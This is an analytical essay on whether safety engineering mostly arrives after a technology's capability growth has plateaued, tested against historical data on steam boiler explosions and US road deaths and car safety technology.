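# Does safety engineering mostly arrive after capability growth plateaus?

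## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Safety engineering is the work of finding out how a technology can hurt people and then changing its design, or the way people use it, so that it hurts fewer of them. According to a common account of its history, engineers first make a machine or a chemical process powerful, and they make it safe only after its performance has stopped improving quickly. People cite this account when they argue about newer technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), and they usually give a few examples rather than dates.

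Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, states the claim plainly in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. He writes that when governments left industry more to itself, "technology came first and safety came later". Early cars had no seat belts or turn signals. Technicians used X-ray machines without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage. Firms sold drugs without testing them. People then learned from disasters, which Crawford considers a reliable path to safety, but one that required deaths first. He counts safety as one dimension of progress, alongside speed, cost and power, so a safer machine is better in the same sense as a faster one. He also thinks the old order has been changing since the 20th century, as people came to expect tests before a product goes on sale.

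*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), a paper by AI researchers, gives much the same account of nuclear power. In this account, early reactor designers focused on getting energy out of fission at all, then added safety devices to designs with serious inherent weaknesses. Engineers began working seriously on reactors that are safe by design only after disasters such as Chernobyl in 1986.

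In both accounts, safety came after power. The claim that performance had stopped growing by the time safety came is separate and much stronger, and neither account includes evidence on it.

### A strong form and a weak form

Capability is what a technology can do for its users, measured by a quantity such as speed, power or plant size. A plateau is a lasting period in which a chosen measure of capability grows far more slowly than before. Exposure is how much people use the technology, and the harm rate is harm divided by exposure, such as deaths per 100 million miles driven. A safety gain is a lasting fall in the harm rate.

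The strong form of the claim is that most of the fall in the harm rate comes after capability has levelled off, and little of it while capability is still climbing steeply. The weak form is that organised safety work starts late, with professions, standards bodies and inspection laws appearing only after a technology has been hurting people for years. The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false, because owners, builders and users may make a technology steadily safer for decades before anyone founds a safety profession. For example, the fact that cars were once sold without seat belts supports the weak form but is almost no evidence for or against the strong form.

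Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, disputes even the weak form, because she rejects the view that safety work is reactive. Leveson (2026) argues in *Safety-III* that analysing accidents afterwards has not been the main approach to safety in any industry in the past 150 years, and that people have always put prevention first while also learning from losses. Hospital staff, for instance, do not wait for a crisis before they control infections. Her view seems less opposed to Crawford's than it looks, because she is describing what safety workers aim at, and an industry can aim at prevention while knowing too little to prevent much. The dates at which harm fell are better evidence than either account.

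### Four dates for the arrival of safety

People can easily get the answer they want by choosing which event counts as the arrival of safety. It could be the invention of a device, its adoption by users, the founding of a profession, the passing of a law or a fall in the harm rate, and these can be decades apart. According to Consumer Reports (2012), carmakers introduced electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, in 1995. US regulators required it on new cars by 2012, and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an insurer-funded research body, expected it to be in 95% of vehicles on the road by 2029. For front airbags, the corresponding dates are the mid-1980s, 1999 and 2016.

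The date of "the law" also depends on which law is counted. Congress passed the federal job-safety act in 1970, but the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* traces government regulation of workplace hazards back to the late 19th century. Using the federal act instead of the first state factory laws makes safety appear to have arrived most of a century later.

A fall in harm usually has several causes rather than one invention. In The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, Crawford credits the end of great city fires to pumps, hydrants, alarms, sprinklers, building codes and the retreat of open flames. Electric light helped replace open flames, but shoddy wiring at first made fires more likely, until fire insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify products. The date of any single invention therefore doesn't show when cities became safe from fire.

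The founding of professions and laws tests the weak form, and the fall in the harm rate tests the strong form. But the harm rate can fall without any activity becoming safer. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* attributes part of the long fall in deaths per worker to people moving from farms, mines and factories into shops and services, although the dangerous trades also became far safer. The Encyclopedia of Chicago gives a similar explanation for part of the city's gradual fall in industrial accidents after businessmen organised a safety council there in 1913.

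### Why totals mislead

The number of people a technology kills is the harm rate multiplied by exposure, so when use grows quickly, deaths can rise even as the harm rate falls. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists 17,870 American road deaths in 1923 and 55,600 in 1972, the worst year on record. Over the same period, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 21.02 to 4.41, but people drove about fifteen times as far, so total deaths tripled. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* reports that between 1913 and 2021 deaths rose by 1,018% while deaths per vehicle fell by 95%.

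Totals can also show the pattern the strong claim predicts when safety is improving at a constant rate. The traffic researcher Siem Oppe pointed to the mechanism in *The development of traffic and traffic safety in six developed countries* (1991), though he was explaining why road deaths peaked around 1970, not studying capability plateaus. Suppose the harm rate falls by a steady 3% a year. While traffic grows by 6% a year, deaths rise by almost 3% a year. When traffic growth slows to 2%, deaths begin to fall by about 1% a year. Someone looking only at the totals might well conclude that safety improvements came after growth slowed, even though the harm rate was falling at the same pace throughout.

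Oppe thought the peak needed no special explanation. Brüde and Elvik (2015), in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, tested this by fitting trends to the years before the peak in six countries and projecting them forward. The projections mostly failed. In four of the six countries, the death rate fell faster after the peak than before it. In the United States, the decline went from 1.9% a year in 1948–72 to 3.3% a year in 1973–2012. In Sweden the decline slowed, and in Denmark the difference was too small to be meaningful. Because traffic growth was slowing too, the faster declines seem to give the strong form some support, but earlier American data weaken it. The Federal Highway Administration's figures imply that the death rate fell about 3.9% a year between 1923 and 1948, before Brüde and Elvik's American series begins, which is faster than in either later period. The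 speed-up after 1972 therefore looks more like a recovery from a slow postwar period than the start of road safety.

### The halfway year

Comparing boilers with medicines requires a single measure of when safety improved. The halfway year is the year by which half of the total proportional fall in a harm rate had occurred. If the rate falls from *a* to *b*, it is the year in which the rate reaches the square root of *a* × *b*. Because proportional falls multiply, a rate that drops from 16 to 1 has its midpoint at 4. Going from 16 to 4 divides the rate by four, and so does going from 4 to 1. The ordinary average, 8.5, would give much more weight to early cuts, made when the rate was high.

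For US roads from 1923 to 2014, the square root of 21.02 × 1.08 is 4.76, and the rate first dropped below that in 1971. (The ordinary average is 11.05, which the country first reached in 1939.) Other reasonable choices give other years:

| Measure and period | Start and end | Midpoint | Halfway year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million miles, 1923–2014 | 21.02 to 1.08 | 4.76 | 1971 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles, 1909–2014 | 45.33 to 1.08 | 7.00 | 1953 |
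| Deaths per 100 million miles, 1923–2024 | 21.02 to 1.19 | 5.00 | 1961, lost in 1962–69, regained in 1970 |
| Deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles, 1923–2014 | 118.33 to 12.58 | 38.58 | 1974 |

The starting year alone changes the answer by 18 years. Starting in 1909, when the rate peaked, captures the whole fall. But the National Safety Council treats 1923 as the first year for which anyone estimated miles driven, which makes the earlier mileage figures doubtful. Its own rate for 1923 is also 18.65 rather than 21.02.

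The halfway year should also be compared with the middle of the record, because a rate that falls by the same percentage every year reaches its halfway point there, however early the safety work began. The middle of 1923–2014 falls between 1968 and 1969, so a halfway year of 1971 suggests a fairly even long-run decline, with no large burst at the end. Counting from 1909, the middle is about 1961 and the halfway year is 1953, so the gains came somewhat early. Each extra year of improvement after a plateau makes the halfway year later, which biases the measure slightly towards the strong form of the claim. A case properly supports that form only if the rate also fell faster after the plateau than before it.

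### Reasons to expect a lag

The simplest reason to expect safety engineering to come late is that engineers learn from accidents, and accidents take time to happen. This predicts that harm rates will fall after disasters and investigations, whether or not capability growth has plateaued. If anything, fast growth gives engineers more accidents to learn from.

A second reason comes from research on how industries mature. In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback proposed a three-phase model, which Utterback later described in detail in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In the "fluid" phase, a few firms sell very different products, change them often and compete on what the products can do. The technology is often "crude, expensive, and unreliable". In the "transitional" phase, buyers understand better what they want, and firms rework their production processes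 to meet rising volume. Then the industry settles on a basic form for the product, called a dominant design, such as the refrigerator with a sealed cooling unit. In the "specific" phase that follows, firms mostly refine the product and cut its cost.

The model describes innovation in general, and applying it to safety is an extension. A fix carries over from one machine to the next only if the machines are alike, so safety gains should speed up after a dominant design appears. But they could also slow down, because in the same model even small changes are expensive once production has settled around one design, and a hazard built into that design could be very hard to remove. Researchers also disagree about what a dominant design is. Murmann and Frenken's review, *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs* (2005), found varied interpretations of its causes and of the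 level at which to look for it, so researchers have some freedom in deciding when one appeared.

Buyers' preferences are another possible cause. Christensen (1997), in *Patterns in the evolution of product competition*, studied excavators, disk drives, executive education and diabetes care. Firms in all four markets competed on functionality until products did more than mainstream customers could use, and then on reliability, convenience and price, in that order. If safety behaves like reliability, it should improve once buyers have enough performance, which may be well before performance stops growing. That is a big assumption, because Leveson argues that safety and reliability are different properties. A reliable gun is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but less safe in the mall.

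Safety may improve because richer societies demand more of it. Crawford argues that people who no longer expect to die of cholera become less willing to accept new dangers. Kopits and Cropper, whose work Brüde and Elvik summarise, found that across 88 countries, road deaths per inhabitant rose with income up to about $8,600 a head in 1985 prices and fell beyond it. Deaths per inhabitant depend on how much people drive as well as how dangerous driving is, so this is weak evidence about the harm rate. If rising income does drive safety, technologies of quite different ages should become safer in the same decades in the same country.

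Slow legal change could also explain why safety lags. According to the publisher's summary of Mark Aldrich's *Safety First*, American work grew more dangerous in the late 19th century partly because the legal system minimised employers' responsibility for accidents. If the law holds safety back, harm should fall soon after legislators or courts change the rules, whatever stage the technology has reached.

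Finally, safety technology can spread slowly because owners take time to replace old equipment. Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) reports an insurers' estimate that forward collision warning would reach 95% of vehicles in 2049, or in 2034 if a rule required it on every new car from 2013. A rapidly growing fleet contains a large share of new machines, so rapid growth should shorten this delay.

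John McDermid, a British safety engineer, describes a different kind of lag in *Playing Catch-Up* (2017). He argues that safety engineering appears to advance mainly by catching up with psychology, human factors and organisational science, and he leaves open whether the field could become more systematic and proactive. Rae, Provan and colleagues are more critical in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), calling safety science stagnant for lack of empirical progress. If these critics are right, a plateau in performance would give safety engineers more time but not necessarily better ideas.

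### The opposite prediction

Some researchers have also argued that growth itself brings safety. Minter (1987) attributed the falling death rate on roads to drivers learning from their collective experience, which grows with each mile driven. Koornstra (1992), in *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety*, rejected that explanation, partly because deaths had fallen faster than injuries and he could not see how individual practice would teach people to avoid only the worst crashes. He thought society as a whole learned over time. In his account, more traffic leads governments to build motorways, owners to replace old cars and legislators to revise the rules, all of which reduce the risk per mile after a delay. Oppe estimated the delay at about ten years and interpreted it as the time needed to plan and carry out safety measures.

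Some safety improvements also make higher performance possible. A train with better brakes can run faster, and Koornstra noted that safer roads and cars allowed traffic speeds to rise. Capability and safety would then rise together, and the extra speed would offset part of the safety gain. His theory differs most clearly from the strong claim in what it predicts when growth slows. Koornstra found that the death rate tended to stop falling, or even rise, after periods of unusually slow traffic growth.

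## Steam boilers

In the 1780s and 1790s, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold steam engines that ran at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have given more power from less fuel, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. Almost as soon as his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built engines without Watt's condenser, using high-pressure steam to push the piston directly. These engines were simple and cheap. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that they suited the Mississippi and its tributaries especially well because fuel was plentiful there while capital and skilled mechanics were scarce.

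Watt's fear soon came true. In 1803 a boiler exploded at Greenwich while the boy who was supposed to be minding it was away fishing for eels. A labourer had shut down the engine but left the safety valve closed, according to a passage from the historian Richard Hills in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005).

### How a boiler bursts

The water in a working boiler is well above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because of the pressure. When the metal tears, the pressure drops and much of the water flashes into steam, which does most of the damage. Marten explained this in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) and added that the pressure had usually risen gradually, or the metal had become too weak to hold the ordinary working pressure. A sudden surge of pressure was rarely the cause.

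Pressure built up when a safety valve stuck, or when attendants wedged it shut or hung extra weight on it to get more power. When the water ran low, metal exposed to the fire had nothing to cool it, so it overheated and softened. Scale, a mineral crust left by the water, had the same effect by keeping water off the plates. Corrosion also weakened the plates by thinning them.

Marten, chief engineer of a boiler insurance company, recorded 1,046 explosions and could assign a cause to 649. He attributed 145 to wear and corrosion, 137 to overpressure and carelessness, 125 to faulty construction or late repairs, 119 to collapsed internal tubes, 114 to low water, scale or bad setting, and 9 to outside causes such as lightning. No group makes up a quarter of the explained cases, so no single device could have prevented most explosions.

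High pressure also left less time to react. According to the early treatise *The steam engine*, if an engine stopped with its valve stuck, the steam in a low-pressure boiler would take the time of twenty strokes to reach three times its working density. A high-pressure boiler held far less steam relative to what the engine used, so it became dangerous much sooner. Still, Langlois and colleagues doubt that high-pressure boats were clearly more dangerous, since low-pressure boilers had injured more Americans up to the early 1830s.

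### Engines ahead of boilers

Nancy Leveson examines this history in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", an essay from the early 1990s that appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers quickly learned about thermodynamics, the action of steam in the cylinder and the strength of engine parts, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how boilers decay or why they explode. They added safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson attributes this to designers who did not understand the failures they were trying to prevent and who assumed operators would be competent, when the real ones had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices.

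She thought software was in a similar position. Computer hardware had improved rapidly, while methods for writing dependable programs had not kept up with the systems people wanted to build. One of her examples is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical parts fail at random. Programs fail because of design errors, and experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make these errors independently.

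Leveson wanted researchers to test whether their techniques worked, and engineers to keep critical programs simple. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had licensed a nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code, while the one under review for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 and combined shutdown with ordinary control. She did not want invention to stop, and she thought Watt's campaign was a poor model because it only delayed high-pressure steam in Britain.

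The lag in knowledge seems real. But Leveson's evidence that the early fixes failed is a rising number of explosions, and steamboat traffic was also rising very fast.

### Steamboats and the two Acts

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. States legislated first, with Alabama passing an inspection law in 1826 and several others following. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within one state.

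In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury funded experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians generally consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran tests that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it. Few people on the rivers heard about these findings. Apart from the Institute's own journal, the report existed in only 500 copies until 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of long abstracts.

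Congress passed its first steamboat safety Act in July 1838, three months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Act required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year but set no standard for the inspections. Federal judges chose the inspectors, and the owners paid them five-dollar fees. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) describes how captains could choose the district with the most lenient inspector. Negligent crews could be charged with manslaughter, but in ten years prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine convictions. Six of the nine offenders later had all or part of their penalty remitted.

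The Act of 1852 was much stronger. The government paid the inspectors and could grant or revoke the licences of engineers and pilots. Every year inspectors filled each boiler with water and pumped it to one and a half times its working pressure. Congress set the standard working pressure at 110 psi for a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch iron plates, so it was tested at 165 psi. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, and owners had to keep the boiler supplied with water even when the boat was not moving.

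Langlois and colleagues estimated traffic on the western rivers, counting passengers and crew, and worked out yearly rates of explosions and deaths. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first Act | 45 | 437 | 2.26 | 22.0 |
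| 1839–43, after the first Act | 39 | 316 | 1.00 | 8.1 |
| 1848–52, before the second Act | 69 | 899 | 0.81 | 10.6 |
| 1853–57, after the second Act | 29 | 232 | 0.23 | 1.9 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 0.22 | 4.2 |

The death rate fell by 63% from before the first Act to after it, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the law, which nearly everyone considered useless, once they allowed for the existing downward trend. Another explanation for the drop is that the design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s. That would fit the idea that fixes spread faster once an industry has a dominant design, though one drop is weak evidence for it.

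During the 1840s the explosion rate fell slightly, but the typical explosion killed more people, so deaths per mile rose. Langlois and colleagues say that boilers grew steadily safer from the beginning. Their figures support this much better for explosions than for deaths.

After the second Act the death rate fell by 82%, and here the statistical evidence suggests that the law helped. Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend that there would be 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 0.22. By 1860 the projected rate was down to 0.37, and the actual rate was again 0.22. When they tested false dates for the law, 1848 and 1850, the effect was no longer significant. The fall was probably due to both the Act and the "doctor" pump, which came into wide use just before it and kept working when the boat stopped. Older pumps ran off the main shaft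 and stopped with the boat, so water ran low at the dock, where most explosions happened.

Press figures from the time exaggerate the fall in deaths after the Act. Mashaw reports that the press compared 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act with 315 in the five years after. The first number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported almost twice as many deaths as inspectors did. Halving the first number still leaves a fall of about 60%.

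Some parts of the programme did not work. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, reports that the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard on hundreds of boats by 1855. The guard relied on a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature. It apparently worked badly, and resistance from the boats' engineers had ended its use by the early 1860s. Inspection also failed to prevent the worst disaster, the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865. The boat had a legal capacity of 376 passengers but left Vicksburg with more than 2,000 people aboard and a hastily patched boiler. The boiler exploded and probably killed more than 1,500 people, over twice as many as died in all the western river explosions of 1853–60.

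### Two countries on land

Congress had dealt only with boats. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that the country had hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and that those on land had almost no supervision.

Britain didn't require inspection on land either. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives recorded deaths of 77 in the 1830s, 209 in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better recording explains some of the rise, but from about 1840 to 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines, so British boilers may well have become more dangerous relative to the power they supplied. Deaths then fell from 82 in 1870 to 33 in 1885, while the use of boilers increased greatly.

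Private bodies did most of the inspecting. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn set up an association of Manchester steam users that sent inspectors to its members' boilers, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. Insurers began to offer inspection along with insurance in 1859, and in 1864 the competition forced the association to guarantee the boilers it inspected. But membership was voluntary. By one estimate, private inspectors inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870, out of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000, and they had no power to shut down an unsafe one. Parliament passed a Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, after deaths had started to fall, and it provided only for reporting and investigating explosions.

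Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain. Private inspection, liability law, medical care and more careful managers may all have helped. He thinks better construction was perhaps important too, especially the use of mild steel, which began to replace wrought iron in 1865. In Leveson's simpler account, Britain finally enforced high standards late in the century and explosions then fell dramatically. But Bartrip's history, which runs to 1890, contains no general inspection requirement, so "enforced" is too strong for the period up to that date.

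Leveson also writes that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905. She seems to have taken the numbers from a 1966 article by the historian John Burke, and no independent count confirms them, but both are plausible. British deaths were already down to a few dozen a year in the mid-1880s. Thomson's *Learning from Ignorance* (2013) describes explosions in America as almost daily events by the end of the century, and one at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in March 1905.

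The figures are totals, and the United States had about twice as many people. But it would have needed 27 times as many boilers to have the same death rate per boiler, which seems very unlikely. Both countries had used high-pressure steam for a century, so the age of the technology can't explain the gap by itself. The cause is harder to identify. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had been inspecting and insuring American boilers since 1866, so the existence of boiler insurance alone doesn't explain the gap either. British engineers of the 1890s blamed the way Americans used and maintained their boilers.

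A second comparison can be made within the United States. Steamboat explosions per mile on the western rivers fell by nearly three quarters within a few years of compulsory inspection, while the number of boiler accidents nationwide was still rising steeply at the end of the century.

### Pressure kept rising

The Brockton boiler was an old backup. An inspector had examined it three months before it exploded, and investigators blamed a hidden defect. After another explosion at a shoe factory in Lynn in 1906, Massachusetts adopted the strictest boiler laws in the country in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee in 1911, issued a national boiler code in 1914 and published it in 1915. Much of the code was basic, such as a definition of maximum allowable working pressure, a minimum distance between rows of rivets and a rule for how much steam a relief valve must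 be able to release. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law.

Explosions then fell to almost none by about 1970. According to Thomson, boilers rarely ran above 150 psi in the 19th century, whereas modern power stations typically run at about 2,400 psi. So American boilers became safe during a sixteenfold rise in pressure, which is the opposite of what the strong form of the claim predicts. Better steel and reliable welding allowed higher pressures and also made boilers safer by removing the weak points around rivet holes. Engineers also learned to find cracks with dyes, magnetic particles and gamma rays.

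On the western rivers, too, safety improved during growth. Builders kept adding power after the engine's basic form had settled, and traffic almost doubled between 1848 and 1857. The explosion rate averaged 4.45 per 100 million person-miles in 1825–29 and 0.18 in 1856–60. The midpoint used for the halfway year is the geometric mean of these rates, 0.90. The rate dipped just below that in 1832 and again in three years of the 1840s, and it stayed below from 1851. Traffic levelled off after 1857, and the explosion rate hardly changed. The British record before 1870 is the best evidence for the strong form, since deaths there grew faster than horsepower for about 30 years, but deaths then fell while steam power was still expanding.

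Thomson's American figures give the number of explosions but not the number of boilers in use. Factories that switched to electricity from a power station no longer needed their own boilers to power engines, so part of the fall in explosions after 1915 may be due to fewer boilers in use.

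## Cars

Unlike the boiler records, American road records include a yearly estimate of use. The Federal Highway Administration gives 21.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1923 and 4.92 in 1961, a fall of about 3.7% a year while traffic grew almost ninefold. Congress passed the main federal law on vehicle safety in 1966. Between then and 2014 the rate fell from 5.50 to 1.08, or about 3.3% a year, while traffic roughly tripled. So American roads became safer about as fast before the federal government regulated car design as they did afterwards.

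Those dates skip the years from 1961 to 1966, when the rate rose by 12%. Splitting the record at 1966 gives a decline of 3.1% a year before the split and 3.3% after. Splitting it at 1961 instead gives 3.7% before and 2.8% after. Neither split shows the decline accelerating much, which is consistent with the halfway year of 1971 for the whole record.

The rise in the early 1960s also had a temporary cause. The first large group of children born after the Second World War was starting to drive, and an 18-year-old is about 2.5 times as likely per mile as a 30-year-old to be in a fatal crash (Kahane, 2015, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*). Congress therefore acted near a peak, and some of the fall after 1966 would have come anyway as those drivers grew older.

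After 2014 the rate stopped falling. It was 1.11 in 2019 and jumped to 1.34 in 2020, when driving fell by 11% but deaths rose by 7%. In 2021 it reached 1.38. TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, slightly above the 2014 figure. The newest estimate is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that sets safety standards for cars. The agency's first-half estimate for 2025 was 1.05, below the full-year rate, so the rate for all of 2026 may also be higher than 1.02.

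Passenger vehicles were about as safe for their occupants in 2024 as in 2014. Counts in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) imply about 0.70 occupant deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 and 0.69 in 2024. Over the same ten years, pedestrian deaths rose from 4,910 to 7,080 and motorcyclist deaths from 4,594 to 6,228, while miles driven rose only 9%.

### Separating the car from everything else

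A falling death rate can come from better cars, better roads, more careful drivers or better hospitals. Kahane, who worked at NHTSA, tried to isolate how much came from better cars. He used the agency's evaluations of individual safety devices, which typically compared crashes of cars built just before a model gained a device with crashes of those built just after.

He explains the method with an example of 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles, all in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns, which give way when the driver's chest hits the wheel, reduce deaths in such crashes by 12.1%, so 879 of these drivers would still have died with them. Three-point belts, which cross the lap and chest, prevent 42% of the remaining deaths and leave 510. Frontal airbags prevent 25.3% of those and leave 381. The three devices together save 619 lives, fewer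 than the 794 obtained by adding the percentages, because each percentage applies only to the deaths that remain.

Kahane then works backwards from actual deaths to estimate how many people would have died without the safety technologies. If 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in 1999 cars, he removes the effect of the airbags, then the belts, then the improved steering columns, and estimates that 1,000 would have died in cars with 1960 equipment. He repeats this for all deaths in NHTSA's census of fatal crashes, which goes back to 1975, and in rougher data he reconstructed for 1960–74. This gives the percentage of potential deaths that vehicle technology prevented each year, and subtracting it from 100 gives an index of the risk due to the vehicle. He estimates that the technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

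The table shows his figures alongside the performance of new vehicles. The last two columns come from EPA (2026), the latest edition of the US Environmental Protection Agency's report on new cars and light trucks.

| Year | Occupant deaths per 100 million miles | Risk due to the vehicle (1955 = 100) | Risk due to everything else (1960 = 100) | Average horsepower, new vehicles | Seconds from 0 to 60 mph, new vehicles |
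|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4.26 | 99.6 | 100 | – | – |
| 1975 | 2.54 | 91 | 65 | 137 | – |
| 1985 | 1.83 | 83 | 52 | 114 | 14.1 |
| 1995 | 1.44 | 66 | 51 | 158 | 10.1 |
| 2005 | 1.15 | 51 | 52 | 209 | 9.0 |
| 2012 | 0.82 | 44 | 43 | 222 | 8.5 |

Vehicle changes and all other factors contributed almost equally to the 81% fall in the occupant death rate over the whole period, but the other factors took effect earlier. They reached half their total effect in 1975, and vehicle changes did so in 1996. The vehicle index was still 87 in 1983 and then halved over the next 29 years, while the index for other factors fell only from 51 to 43.

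Much of the early fall in the death rate came from changes in where people drove and who was driving. Interstate highways carried 3.7% of the country's traffic in 1960 and 19.4% in 1980, and their death rate per mile is half that of other main roads. More people lived in and around cities, where driving is less deadly. More women drove, and they have fewer fatal crashes per mile than men. The postwar generation aged out of its most dangerous driving years. In the mid-1970s, an energy crisis and a national speed limit of 55 mph also helped. So "everything else" includes both deliberate safety work, such as building divided highways, and population changes that safety engineering did not cause.

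Another limitation of the index is that it covers only technologies that carmakers introduced from 1956 on, so it would be nearly flat before 1960 no matter how much cars had improved. It leaves out earlier improvements. Between the early 1920s and the late 1930s, American manufacturers went from mechanical brakes, often on the rear wheels only, to hydraulic brakes on all four. They began fitting laminated safety glass windshields in the late 1920s, and by the later 1930s most had replaced wood-framed bodies with steel ones.

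Nobody can repeat Kahane's calculation for these changes, because researchers did not start collecting detailed records of car crashes until the 1950s. His results for later devices of the same kind offer a rough guide. He estimates that vehicle technology saved 27,621 lives in 2012, of which dual brake cylinders and front disc brakes account for only 482. He does not include the stronger windshields of the 1960s among his life-saving technologies. But going from two braked wheels to four was a bigger change than going from drum brakes to discs, so the early gains could have been considerably larger. Deaths per mile fell by 71% between 1923 and 1955, and better cars probably explain some of the drop, though no one can say how much.

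### Power and speed

The vehicle index fell faster while horsepower was growing than while it was not, contrary to the strong form of the claim. The average power of new vehicles fell from 137 horsepower in 1975 to 102 in 1981, as high petrol prices and fuel-economy rules pushed buyers and makers towards lighter cars. The index fell only slightly, from 91 in 1975 to 88 in 1982. Average power then more than doubled, to 222 horsepower in 2012, while the index fell to 44. Average power had reached 258 horsepower by 2024.

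The underlying engine technology has not plateaued. The EPA divides an engine's power by its size, which removes the effect of changes in engine size. By this measure, petrol engines have gained about 0.02 horsepower per cubic inch every year for 50 years, in almost a straight line.

A reasonable objection to using horsepower is that people buy cars mainly to get somewhere, and extra power is of little use on a road with a speed limit. A Model T of the 1910s could go little more than 40 mph. By the late 1960s ordinary cars could cruise at 70, and many states already allowed 70 mph or more on their best roads. Today most rural interstate limits are between 65 and 80 mph. Measured by travel speed, capability levelled off around 1970, just before the vehicle index began its long fall, so the strong form of the claim fits the design of the car quite well.

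The objection fits the death rate much less well. The rate fell by more than three quarters between 1923 and 1961, while better roads and cars let people travel faster and faster. The objection also assumes that drivers stopped caring about performance once they could cruise at the speed limit, but they kept buying quicker cars. The average new vehicle's 0–60 mph time fell from 15.6 seconds in 1980 to 7.5 in 2024, which makes a real difference when merging or overtaking.

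For car design, the answer depends on how capability is measured. Most of the known safety gains came after travel speed plateaued, but while power and acceleration were growing rapidly. Travel speed seems closer to what a car does for its users. But its plateau doesn't explain the timing of the gains well, because they followed research, law and drivers' habits.

### From crash research to belt laws

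Hugh DeHaven, an American who had survived an aircraft collision as a young pilot, wanted to know why some people live through violent impacts. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and concluded that the body can withstand very large forces if they act briefly and over a wide area. This suggested that designers could save people without preventing the crash. DeHaven led a crash injury research project at Cornell University, and by the early 1950s the project was collecting police and medical reports on car accidents. One of its main findings was that people thrown out of a car were much more likely to die than people who stayed inside.

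John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor, used himself to test how much force the body could survive. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled to 632 mph and stopped in 1.4 seconds, surviving more than 40 times the force of gravity. He also pressed the Air Force to study cars, because it was losing about as many airmen on the roads as in the air. So researchers were learning how to protect people in crashes during the 1950s, while American carmakers were competing hard on horsepower. But by then Americans had been dying in cars in large numbers for some 40 years, and that delay supports the weak form of the claim.

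Ford tried to sell safety with its 1956 models. They had stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub, and buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Henry Ford II reportedly remarked that Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars.

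The evidence for that lesson is weak. The American car market shrank in 1956 after a record year in 1955, and Chevrolet had a popular new V8 engine. Published figures for belt orders range from about one Ford buyer in fifty to about one in seven, and the higher figure would be a respectable start for an unfamiliar option. Critics of the industry also say that General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, pressed Ford to drop the campaign. One year's sales can't show which explanation is right, but carmakers acted on the lesson anyway and said little about safety in their advertising for years afterwards.

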